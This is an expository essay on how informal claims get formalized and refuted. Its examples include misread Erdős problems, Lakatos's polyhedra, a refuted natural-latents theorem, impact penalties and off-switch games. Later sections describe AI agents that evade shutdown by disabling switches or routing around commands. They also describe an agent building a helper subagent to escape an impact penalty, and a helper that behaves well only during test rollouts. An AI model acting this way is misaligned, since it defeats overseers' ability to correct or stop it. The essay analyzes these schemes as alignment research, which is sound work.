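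In one step that assumed 3^x = 5, the researchers changed a correct 45 to 51. When the specialized model Kimina translated the altered step, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise never holds and the wrong result follows from it. Kimina had correctly declared x to be a real number when it translated the unaltered step.

A whole proof can also differ from the argument it was meant to formalize. In the project on inverse problems, AI agents received the flawed prose arguments that relied on the nearly empty theorem, and produced correct Lean proofs that did not use that theorem. This was a good outcome for anyone who only wanted to know whether the methods converge, but a reader could not tell from the Lean proofs that the prose arguments had failed.

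Silent correction is especially harmful when the purpose is to test a claim that may be false. Suppose an AI system formalizes the quiz scheme and defines an answer as one of the letters A to D. It also assumes, reasonably, that a single letter on a screen can't affect anyone's savings. Every policy is then harmless, and the safety claim is provable. The manipulative answer, which was the best evidence against the scheme, can no longer be expressed, because a letter can't contain a false warning about a bank. The designers wanted a system that answers in sentences, but a reader who saw only a successful proof would have little reason to check how the file defines an answer.

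### Correct answers to the wrong question

Problems can also be misstated without Lean. Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that in December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems the site still listed as open. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose.

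Aletheia's own checking step left 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians were able to give a clear verdict on 200 of them:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 were technically correct.
- Of those 63, only 13 solved the problem that Erdős had intended.

The other 50 correct solutions answered a different question, often a trivial one. In some cases the error was in the website's copy of the problem or, as with Problem 75, in Erdős's own text. Usually, though, Aletheia had used a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term, such as the wrong one of two operations that mathematicians call convolution. It had not been given the definitions on Bloom's site.

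Feng and colleagues found it harder to establish whether a solution addressed the intended problem, and whether it was already in the literature, than to check the mathematics. Their count was higher than 13 before they investigated these two questions. Four of the 13 seemed to be new, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) still gives that number.

About four in five of the correct solutions therefore did not solve the intended problem. The same share of valid counterexamples to alignment schemes need not be spurious, because the ratio depends heavily on the problems and on what the solver knows about them. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean. When an earlier AI system resolved 44 of them, human reviewers found no misstatements in those 44. Such conjectures mostly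 involve whole numbers and elementary operations, which leave less room for misunderstanding than most mathematics does, and far less than words like "manipulate".

The Erdős study gives evidence of a selection effect that should also apply to safety claims. If a problem is easier when misread than when read as intended, a solver is more likely to succeed on the misreading, so misreadings will be overrepresented among its correct answers. Adamczewski expects the same of the integer sequences, where misstated conjectures are probably easier to resolve than faithful ones. A program that searches for counterexamples to a safety claim has the same bias, because it reports whichever case it finds first.

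But the strength of this effect depends on how hard the intended problem is. The Erdős problems were on the list because at least one mathematician had looked for a published solution and found none, so a quick and easy answer was suspicious. A new alignment scheme may have had only a handful of readers, and its flaw may be simple, so a quick and easy counterexample to it could well be genuine.

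## What the authors meant, and which repairs are fair

A reader has to know what an informal claim meant before calling its formal statement unfaithful. Sometimes the author wrote the claim down wrongly, published two versions, or never decided what it covered. Readers can ask an alignment scheme's author what the claim meant, if the author is alive and willing to answer, but an author who has just seen a counterexample has a motive to remember meaning something that the counterexample doesn't refute.

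### Three problems by Erdős

In November 2025 Aristotle, an automated prover built by the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. The problem starts with a few whole numbers that are small enough in a precise sense, such as 3, 4 and 7. It asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of a given number at most once. Erdős published an easier version, which allows the zeroth power, 1, and a harder one, which does not.

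Aristotle solved the easier version. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explains the problem's history in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server. The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, and Erdős alone posed the easier one in two rather obscure collections in 1997. Bloom thinks Erdős may have meant to pose the harder version in 1997 and misstated it, but he calls this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. In that case, Erdős may have meant what he wrote. Aristotle answered a question that Erdős published, but nobody can tell whether Erdős meant to ask it.

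Erdős's other papers show what he meant by Problem 75. The problem is to find an infinite graph (a network of points and links) that needs uncountably many colours if linked points must differ in colour, but in which every large finite piece contains many points with no links between them. The AI agent Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to the version on Bloom's website. That version matched a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Feng and colleagues learned from outside experts that the paper's wording was flawed. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a joint paper of 1982 and in another paper of 1995.

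A stronger form of the question provides further evidence. The correct wording limits the graph to ℵ₁ points, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. Without that limit, a much larger graph solves the problem, and the 1982 paper already contains essentially that solution. Erdős is very unlikely to have posed as open a problem whose solution he had already published.

Problem 978 may never have had a precise intended version. It concerns a polynomial f of degree k, with whole-number coefficients, that can't be factored. It asked whether f(n) is (k−2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides it. *Formal Conjectures* reports that several attempts to formalize this question led to a new version with extra assumptions. Now k must be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and for every prime p, some value f(n) must not be divisible by p^(k−2).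 The last assumption excludes polynomials such as

f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8

Here k = 5. Any five consecutive whole numbers include at least two even ones, one of which is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. Every f(n) is therefore a multiple of 2³, so none is 3-power-free. Erdős would presumably have dismissed this polynomial, but that doesn't mean he had a complete list of exclusions in mind.

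### Making a concept exact

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of work *explication*. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he describes it as replacing a vague concept with an exact one. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which had once included whales, with a narrower one that supports more general laws. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow, but he didn't insist on close similarity. He thought an explication should be judged by how well it serves its purpose, and that it made little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong, because the old concept has no exact boundary.

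On this view, anyone who formalizes "deceive" partly chooses what it will mean. Under one definition, a system deceives its user whenever its answer leaves the user with a false belief, even if the user misread a true sentence. Under another, a system deceives only by asserting something false, so a system that misleads people with carefully selected truths deceives nobody. A counterexample to a safety claim under one definition may not be a counterexample under the other. The choice between them can't be settled with a dictionary, but it might be settled by the designers' purpose. If they want people to be able to make sound decisions based on the answers, the second definition is a poor choice.

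P. F. Strawson, another philosopher, objected that explication can change the subject and leave the original problem unsolved. Safety claims run this risk, because a system can be proved never to deceive in a narrow sense and still mislead people. Carnap's freedom to choose a definition is easiest to defend when the designers use it before anyone starts looking for counterexamples.

### Lakatos and Euler's formula

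Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared as a series of articles in 1963–64, is the classic study of what mathematicians do when a counterexample arrives. It takes place in an imaginary classroom, where a teacher and his students discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra. If a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof:

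1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. The formula now requires V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

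A *local* counterexample refutes a step of the proof, and a *global* one refutes the conclusion. Removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face but no edges or corners, so step 3 is false as stated. But the formula still holds for the cube, and the teacher can repair the step by removing triangles from the outside in a suitable order. A cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it is a global counterexample, because 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. It is also a local one, because nobody can stretch it flat after removing a face.

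One way the students respond to global counterexamples is *monster-barring*, which means changing the definition so that the counterexample no longer counts as a polyhedron. One student defines a polyhedron as a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube becomes two polyhedra. Another student then produces two tetrahedra joined along an edge (6 − 11 + 8 = 3), and the definition has to change again.

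*Exception-barring* means accepting the counterexample and restricting the claim to safer cases, such as convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The restricted theorem is true, but it leaves out an L-shaped block, for which the formula also works (12 − 18 + 8 = 2), and it doesn't explain why the formula fails for other shapes.

*Monster-adjustment* means describing the object differently. The small stellated dodecahedron gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if its faces are taken to be twelve interlocking five-pointed stars. Counting the 60 triangles visible on its surface as its faces gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

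Lakatos prefers *lemma-incorporation*, which means finding the step that the counterexample breaks and making it an assumption of the theorem. A picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 and, like the hollow cube, can't be stretched flat after losing a face. Adding the assumption that a polyhedron can be stretched flat in this way excludes both objects for the same reason and keeps the L-shaped block. A large cube with a small cube in the middle of its top face (16 − 24 + 11 = 3) meets this assumption but breaks step 2, because a line across the ring-shaped face around the small cube doesn't divide the ring in two, so the theorem needs a second assumption, about faces.

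### Tests of a fair repair

Lakatos's names for repairs describe what a repair does, not whether it is fair. Requiring the quiz system's episodes to contain at least one score is monster-barring, but it is unobjectionable. Lemma-incorporation can be unfair. The manipulative answer shows that the quiz designers' argument depends on the best-scoring answer always being harmless. If they add that as an assumption, their claim becomes true but has almost no content.

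After a fair repair, a claim should still cover the cases that made it worth having. Euler's formula restricted to cubes is true but useless. Restricting it to "polyhedra that satisfy Euler's formula" keeps every case where it holds but makes it true by definition, and the repaired quiz claim is not much better.

The new assumption should also have some motivation apart from the counterexample. Requiring episodes to have scores meets this test, because an episode without scores can't train anything, whether or not it also leads to division by zero. The new assumption in Problem 978 passes too, because there is no point asking how often something happens when a fixed divisor makes it impossible. For an alignment scheme, the best evidence is a sentence the author wrote before the counterexample, or a step in the original argument that makes sense only if the author was already making the assumption.

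The number of failures a repair removes also matters. If the designers forbid answers that mention banks, the next search will find one that frightens the questioner about their landlord. Having a second person check every factual statement before the questioner gives a score makes it much harder for false alarms of any kind to get through, although a true and alarming remark still could.

Safety claims raise a further difficulty, because somebody has to make any extra assumption true. In a theorem about polyhedra, such as Euler's formula, an extra assumption only narrows the theorem. The designers of a scheme can easily ensure that every episode has a score, but they can't ensure that no questioner is ever frightened.

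### Should authors be held to their words?

There is a good case for reading a paper strictly. Readers have only the author's words, and engineers who build a system from a paper will build what it describes. If authors can always explain afterwards what they meant, no counterexample can ever count against them. Pedantic readings can also be productive, as with Problem 978.

But a sufficiently literal reader can find a counterexample to almost any informal text. If every empty set and zero-length episode refuted a scheme, nearly all schemes would be refuted, and refutation would not help anyone decide which ones are dangerous. In the discussion of Problem 124, the mathematician Joseph Myers points out that the literal form of a problem can be much easier to prove or disprove than its author intended. Mathematicians can then reword the problem to keep the idea and block the easy argument,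 and nobody regards this as cheating.

A reasonable compromise is to expect authors to admit that the published claim was false and correct it, but to judge the scheme by what they originally meant. If an author can show that the assumption added in the correction was part of the idea before the counterexample appeared, the scheme survives. Otherwise the corrected version is a new proposal, which may be good but needs its own search for counterexamples.

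### "Aligned at capacity c"

ALBA is a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for building a capable AI system in stages. A person trains an assistant that is fast but makes no better decisions than the person. The person and several copies of the assistant then work together, slowly, to make better decisions, and this group trains the next assistant. Each round is supposed to produce a more capable assistant that is still aligned.

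*ALBA*, a critical post about the proposal, argues that "aligned" has no meaning apart from an agent's capacity. Its example is a reward r that fits human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people think to test. Each agent passes r on to its successor, until one is powerful enough to take over and push the world into circumstances that nobody had considered, where maximizing r is a disaster for humans. The disaster comes from the increase in capacity, since the agents' goal never changed.

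Christiano replied that by "aligned at capacity c" he meant that the agent tries to do what we want, with competence c, for *every input*, not just everyday ones. On his reading, an agent that picks r when people can see that r is against their interests has already failed to do its best for them, so the counterexample violates an assumption of the scheme.

This repair works fairly well. It removes every counterexample that depends on an agent being aligned only in familiar situations. "Trying to do what we want" is also a natural meaning for "aligned", so the assumption doesn't look ad hoc. Another commenter pointed to some evidence in Christiano's earlier descriptions of ALBA, in which each round is supposed to improve the feedback so that it handles increasingly unusual situations. If that works, the agents don't all end up with r.

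This requires a much more demanding assumption, and Christiano left open whether anyone could satisfy it. He gave the example of a system that learns from labelled examples. He thought it was basically trying to do what he wants, but might generalize catastrophically to situations it has never seen. The critic replied that this probably summed up the whole objection. Christiano considered such failures a separate problem of making machine learning reliable, which would arise even with a correct reward. The critic wasn't persuaded, because ALBA seems needlessly complicated if the reward is not the problem.

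Both have a point, because they are talking about different claims. The counterexample doesn't refute the claim that agents who try to help on every input can train successors who do the same, but it does count against a team that tests its agents on everyday inputs and then calls them aligned. A third commenter worried that people may not notice that r is against their interests until they feel the effects, and Christiano's definition doesn't remove that worry.

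Christiano also conceded that his abstractions were a likely place for the whole approach to fail. He suggested that critics ask whether the intuitive idea of an agent doing its best is coherent, and whether it is strong enough to support his argument. A counterexample to one wording of that idea can't settle either question.

### A theorem about natural latents

The dispute over natural latents is easier to judge because both sides had a precise theorem. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. This matters if people want to understand what an AI system is thinking. They imagine two agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain their observations with different hidden quantities, or *latents*.

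A latent Λ is *natural* for two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions. Under *mediation*, X₁ gives no further information about X₂ given Λ. Under *redundancy*, either observation alone gives as much information about Λ as both together. The online version of *Natural Latents* gives the example of two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either portion reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no information about the other.

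Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory needs a measure of error. Wentworth and Lorell used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

It measures the average penalty for predicting with Q when the outcomes actually follow P. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

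JS(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL and JS divergence treat tiny probabilities differently. Suppose an event happens 1% of the time. If Q gives it a probability of 10⁻⁹, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.15. If Q gives it 10⁻⁹⁰, KL(P‖Q) is about 2.0, and it keeps growing as Q's estimate shrinks. JS is about 0.0035 in both cases. M(x), the average of P(x) and Q(x), is always at least half of P(x), so the ratio P(x)/M(x) inside the logarithm never exceeds 2.

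In the 2025 post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell claimed to prove a theorem about replacing one latent with another. They replaced a latent Λ that satisfies redundancy to within an error ε with a new latent Λ′, drawn at random using only X₂ and the probabilities that X₂ gives for Λ. Someone who knows X₂ then learns nothing more about Λ′ from X₁. The claimed theorem is that someone who knows X₁ also learns little more about Λ′ from X₂, at most 9ε.

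Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood started working through the proof for practice and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, as they recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The proof replaces KL with a simpler distance, which is a good approximation only if P(x)/Q(x) is close to 1. To bring the ratio close to 1, the proof shrinks all the errors towards zero, but this also shrinks P(x) and Q(x) in proportion. If P(x) and Q(x) start at one and four in a thousand, they may end at one and four in a billion, and their ratio is still a quarter.

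They also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, with an error more than ten times the original. A simpler counterexample, with a warning lamp and a siren, shows how the theorem can fail. The lamp (X₂) lights with a small probability 2u. The siren (X₁) sounds half the time when the lamp is lit and never when it is off. Let Λ be whether the siren sounds. Someone who knows X₁ knows Λ, so that error is zero. Someone who knows only X₂ is unsure of Λ when the lamp is lit, which gives an error of 2u · ln 2, or about 1.4u.

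Now draw Λ′ from the lamp alone. If the lamp is off, Λ′ is "no". If it is lit, toss a coin. A person who knows only that the siren is silent will assume that the lamp is off, and will give "yes" a probability of about u/2. But with probability u the lamp is lit and the siren silent, and then the probability of "yes" is really 1/2. The ratio between these two probabilities is 1/u, and the new error comes to about u · (½ ln(1/u) + 0.15). Dividing the new error by the old one cancels the factor u but leaves the logarithm:

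| u | New error ÷ old error (KL) | New error ÷ old error (JS) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 74.9 | 0.9 |

The stated limit of 9 fails once u is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and no other fixed limit would hold either. The theorem assumes that every combination of outcomes is possible, but giving the impossible combinations a far smaller probability barely changes these figures.

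Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had taken them for numerical error. That guess was understandable, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and so stores 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ as exactly 1. One of the two critics was also convinced at first that the cause was numerical error, and spent a day looking for the bug before they turned to higher-precision software. Wentworth and Lorell then strengthened the counterexample themselves, using probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹.

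They could have tried exception-barring by excluding all probabilities below some minimum. But the exact arrangement of the molecules in a portion of gas has a probability far smaller than 10⁻⁹⁰, so this repair would have excluded one of the examples that made the theory attractive. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* discusses an earlier counterexample from the same line of research that also involved tiny probabilities. One possible reply it discusses is to build the theory around a single true distribution that both agents try to learn.

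Lorell changed the measure of error instead. About two weeks after the refutation, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved that, under JS, each of the new latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the old latent's errors. The proof works because the square root of JS, unlike KL, obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

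The new theorem covers every case the old one did and removes all counterexamples that depend on tiny probabilities. Its weak point is the motivation for using JS. Lorell wrote that JS looked somewhat ad hoc beside KL, and wanted a better reason for choosing it. A commenter defended KL as the principled choice because it measures what a mind loses by predicting with the wrong model. JS also hardly reflects some large errors, such as when a model gives a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ to an event that happens 1% of the time.

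The failed theorem had also been a step in a larger proof. A *stochastic* natural latent may include some randomness that the observations don't determine, while a *deterministic* one is almost determined by either observation alone. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed to show that whenever the first kind exists, so does the second, with an error larger by at most a constant factor. The counterexample refuted the resampling theorem and so invalidated this proof, but it left the conclusion open, which makes it what Lakatos called a local counterexample to the larger result and a global one to the resampling theorem. At the time, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

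Gillen and Harwood thought the larger claim was true. They searched for a counterexample for weeks, and in the worst case they found, the deterministic error was about 1.82 times the stochastic one. In August 2026 Lorell published a Lean proof, written with the help of large language models, in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. The proof uses KL, the original measure, and gives a constant of 1,771. Others have since reduced the constant to 96, and one of them reports a Lean proof that it can't be lower than 1.948.

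The counterexample therefore refuted the resampling theorem under KL for every constant, and invalidated the first proof of the larger claim. The larger claim still holds under KL, and the idea behind resampling works under a different measure. The central result of *Natural Latents*, which gives conditions that guarantee one agent's latent is a function of another's, was unaffected because its proof doesn't use resampling. For about a year, though, *Natural Latents* could no longer claim that concentrating on deterministic latents lost no generality.

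## Impact penalties and the off switch: two schemes tested by counterexample

Changing the measure of error saved the idea behind a refuted theorem about natural latents. Researchers have tried the same kind of repair on a formula for limiting the damage an AI system does, but the counterexample has kept recurring.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is a scheme for agents whose designers may have given them the wrong reward function. Designers can correct a reward function once they see the agent misbehave, but by then it may have broken something that nobody can replace. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, therefore want the agent to stay able to pursue the right goal, even though nobody can tell it what that goal is. They rely on a correlation between the ability to reach one goal and the ability to reach others.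 An agent that wrecks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to reach, and the right goal is probably one of them. So an agent that stays able to reach a set of arbitrary goals should usually stay able to reach the right one.

### A price on changing one's own abilities

The designers supply some auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then did its best for Rᵢ, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total change it makes to these values, compared with doing nothing:

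Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

The agent maximizes its ordinary reward R minus a scaled version of the penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the values for doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for fetching a parcel. The quick way is to shove a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out again. Walking round the crate takes longer and earns 0.9. There are three auxiliary goals: having the crate by the door, having it by the window, and having the robot at its charger. If each route counts as a single action, the values might be:

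| Action | Crate by door | Crate by window | Robot at charger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Shove the crate | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Walk round it | 4 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The scale is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. With λ = 0.5, shoving the crate is worth 1 − 0.5 × 8/10 = 0.6, and walking round it is worth 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2/10 = 0.89. The robot walks round, although its own reward function has no term for crates.

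Turner and colleagues tried the scheme in five tiny grid worlds, including one with a crate like this. Five random auxiliary reward functions were enough to make the agent careful.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not penalize an agent for hiding from its operators when it is about to be shut down. Hiding would leave the agent able to do far more than it could if switched off, which counts as a gain.

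The simplest version of the impact penalty failed a test with an off switch. In that world, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at once incurs only a small penalty, because an agent that did nothing for one step could still disable it at the next. When the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1. Comparing with shutdown instead would have given 250 at the discount rate in their experiments. To repair this, they used *rollouts*, which look several steps ahead and compare a future where the agent acts and then does nothing with one where it does nothing throughout.

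### A helper that costs nothing

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, found a more damaging counterexample. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* presents it in a grid world where an agent, A, earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, and A's ability to do that depends on its distance from the button. Suppose A is five steps away and each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a tenth. A's ability is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A step towards the red button would raise it to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the penalty would be about 0.07 before scaling.

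The parts of a second robot are lying beside A. Fitting two parts together takes one turn, and so does doing nothing. Either way, A is still five steps from the red button, so the penalty for building is zero. A programs this helper to stand still for two turns and then pursue A's goal by any means. The penalty for switching it on is also zero, because A could still go straight to the red button without the helper blocking the way.

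From then on, A does nothing. Because the penalty compares A's action with doing nothing, it stays at zero whatever the helper does. The helper has no penalty. In an earlier version of the example, some squares give a robot the power to teleport anywhere. The penalty keeps A, but not the helper, away from those squares.

This is a valid counterexample to the claim that an agent maximizing R_AUP won't bring about large gains in power. It doesn't affect the results from the original grid worlds, where the agent could push things but not build anything. A real software agent, though, wouldn't need loose robot parts, since it can routinely start another program. The hardest step is designing a helper that leaves every auxiliary value unchanged, and this gets harder as the number of auxiliary goals grows. Armstrong answers that a capable agent would also have many more ways to arrange this, and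 that the helper doesn't have to bring the penalty to zero, only below the penalty for doing the job directly.

### What became of the repairs

An obvious repair is to count the helper's power as A's, but that requires a definition of a helper. A could achieve the same result by setting a boulder rolling towards the blue button, and the question of what something could achieve if it tried doesn't apply to a boulder. One commenter compared the problem to deciding whether parents are to blame when their son breaks a vase, which depends on his age and much else, and doubted that a simple formula could settle it. Another thought the question of responsibility was a distraction.

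Banning helpers would remove one failure but leave its cause in place, just as forbidding the quiz system to mention banks would. Suppose the direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so walking along it would increase A's ability to reach the red button. If A first disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can take that route without a penalty. Armstrong argues that, in general, the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own later actions.

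Rollouts don't solve the problem in general. If the rollout assumes that A will follow some test policy, A can program the helper to protect A's abilities while A follows that policy and to do as it likes otherwise. Some car makers used the same trick with software that cleaned up the exhaust only during emissions tests. The trick fails if the test policy is to do nothing, because A really is doing nothing and the helper can't tell the test from A's actual behavior. The measure then behaves like one that compares the world with how it would have been if A had never acted.

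That comparison, called the *inaction baseline*, restrains the helper somewhat. It protects well against losses of ability. If A has the only pair of legs and gives them to the helper, A can no longer reach the red button and is penalized. But the baseline does much less to prevent gains. A can stay where it is while the helper walks right past the red button, provided A can't order it onto the button. The helper still can't freely press the button, so the rule against gaining the power to do something has weakened into a rule against doing it. The difference matters a great deal for something like shutting down a city's electricity, because a system that could do so at any moment would still obey the weaker rule.

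The inaction baseline also has a counterexample, which is why Turner and colleagues had avoided it. An agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have been destroyed if the agent had never acted, so the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this, but fails in a case from Victoria Krakovna, who researches side effects. An agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will now blow in and break a vase. Closing the door would save the vase, which changes what the agent can do compared with leaving the door open, so the agent is penalized for closing it.

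In 2020 Turner proposed a more thorough change. The agent's own reward function would serve as the auxiliary goal, and the penalty would count only increases in its ability to earn that reward. Turner reasoned that an agent seeks power to serve its own goal, so it can't disguise a gain in power without giving up the benefit. Armstrong replied with a helper that holds A back for one turn if A finishes it on time, but not if A pauses for a turn and finishes it late. Working and pausing then leave A with the same prospects, so the penalty vanishes again. Another critic pointed out that a system rewarded for designing viruses would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape. This objection denies that a lack of power-seeking is enough for safety, and it doesn't depend on any loophole.

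Turner maintained that the idea, "achieve your goal without gaining power", was distinct from every formula for it. Critics had declared AUP doomed before, over problems that turned out to be fixable. But Turner largely accepted Armstrong's diagnosis and conceded that this problem had survived all the other improvements. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to stop power-seeking within utility maximization. Turner was also pessimistic because, even with a perfect control for impact, competing firms would be tempted to allow a little more impact, and training might produce a system with a different goal.

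The counterexample therefore refutes more than one formula and threatens any penalty that measures an agent's power by what that agent could later achieve. It doesn't show that every impact measure must fail. A measure of what *people* can still do might withstand it, and is arguably closer to what anyone cares about when a vase breaks. Turner told AXRP that the robot's abilities are easier to specify, and that measuring a human's available actions raises problems that Turner didn't know how to solve.

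*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the penalty's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs. This method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, even with finite data. Operators can check this rate, which they could never do with "power". But the guarantee covers only the outcomes that somebody counts, so a helper could do damage out of sight without affecting the rate.

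### Why an uncertain robot waits

AUP puts a brake on an agent whose goal may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, instead study a robot that knows it may be wrong about what the human wants. The robot is considering some action worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot doesn't. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U.
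- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then allows the action or switches the robot off.

The robot wants whatever is best for the human. A rational human will allow the action if its value to them, U, is positive and press the switch if U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting immediately or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

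For example, suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Now suppose the human presses the wrong button with probability p. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − p, and a bad one with probability p. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

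This falls below 2 once p exceeds 0.4, and the robot stops waiting. Acting without asking would be a mistake 40% of the time, so the robot defers only to a human who errs less often than that. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see some sense in this, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also study humans who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a version where the human sends a signal about their preferences and the robot learns from it. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves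 the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

Designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that their model leaves out any source of information about U other than the human's decision. Suppose the robot in the example could disable its switch, find out U another way, and then act only if U was positive. That would be worth 6, as much as waiting for a perfect human and more than waiting for one who ever makes a mistake, so the robot would defer to the human only until it had a better source of information.

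### A robot that is unsure about the wrong thing

The robot in the off-switch game doesn't know U, but the probabilities it assigns to U's possible values are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when they aren't. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a robot tries to maximize a human's reward while learning what that reward is.

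In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. Depending on the human's preferences, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and advises the robot accordingly. Nine robots in ten have the correct reward function. In the tenth, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is still uncertain which and still listens to the human, but because both values are greater than 1, it takes the risky action whatever the human advises.

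In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the risky action is a disaster, which lowers the human's average payoff across all games by 2.5. The other 95% add at most 1.45 to that average, so the human would be better off without the robot.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because switching off is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. Carey then tries several remedies:

- If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human can do well. They recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot ignores them. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.
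- If the robot can get round the place where the command would reach it, the faulty robot does so, and the disaster returns.
- If the designers offer a large reward for shutting down, working robots shut down too and nobody gains anything.
- If they pay the robot exactly what it would have earned by continuing, the result depends on trifles. A detour that costs the robot slightly more than it gains keeps the switch safe. A detour that pays slightly more, perhaps because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, does not.

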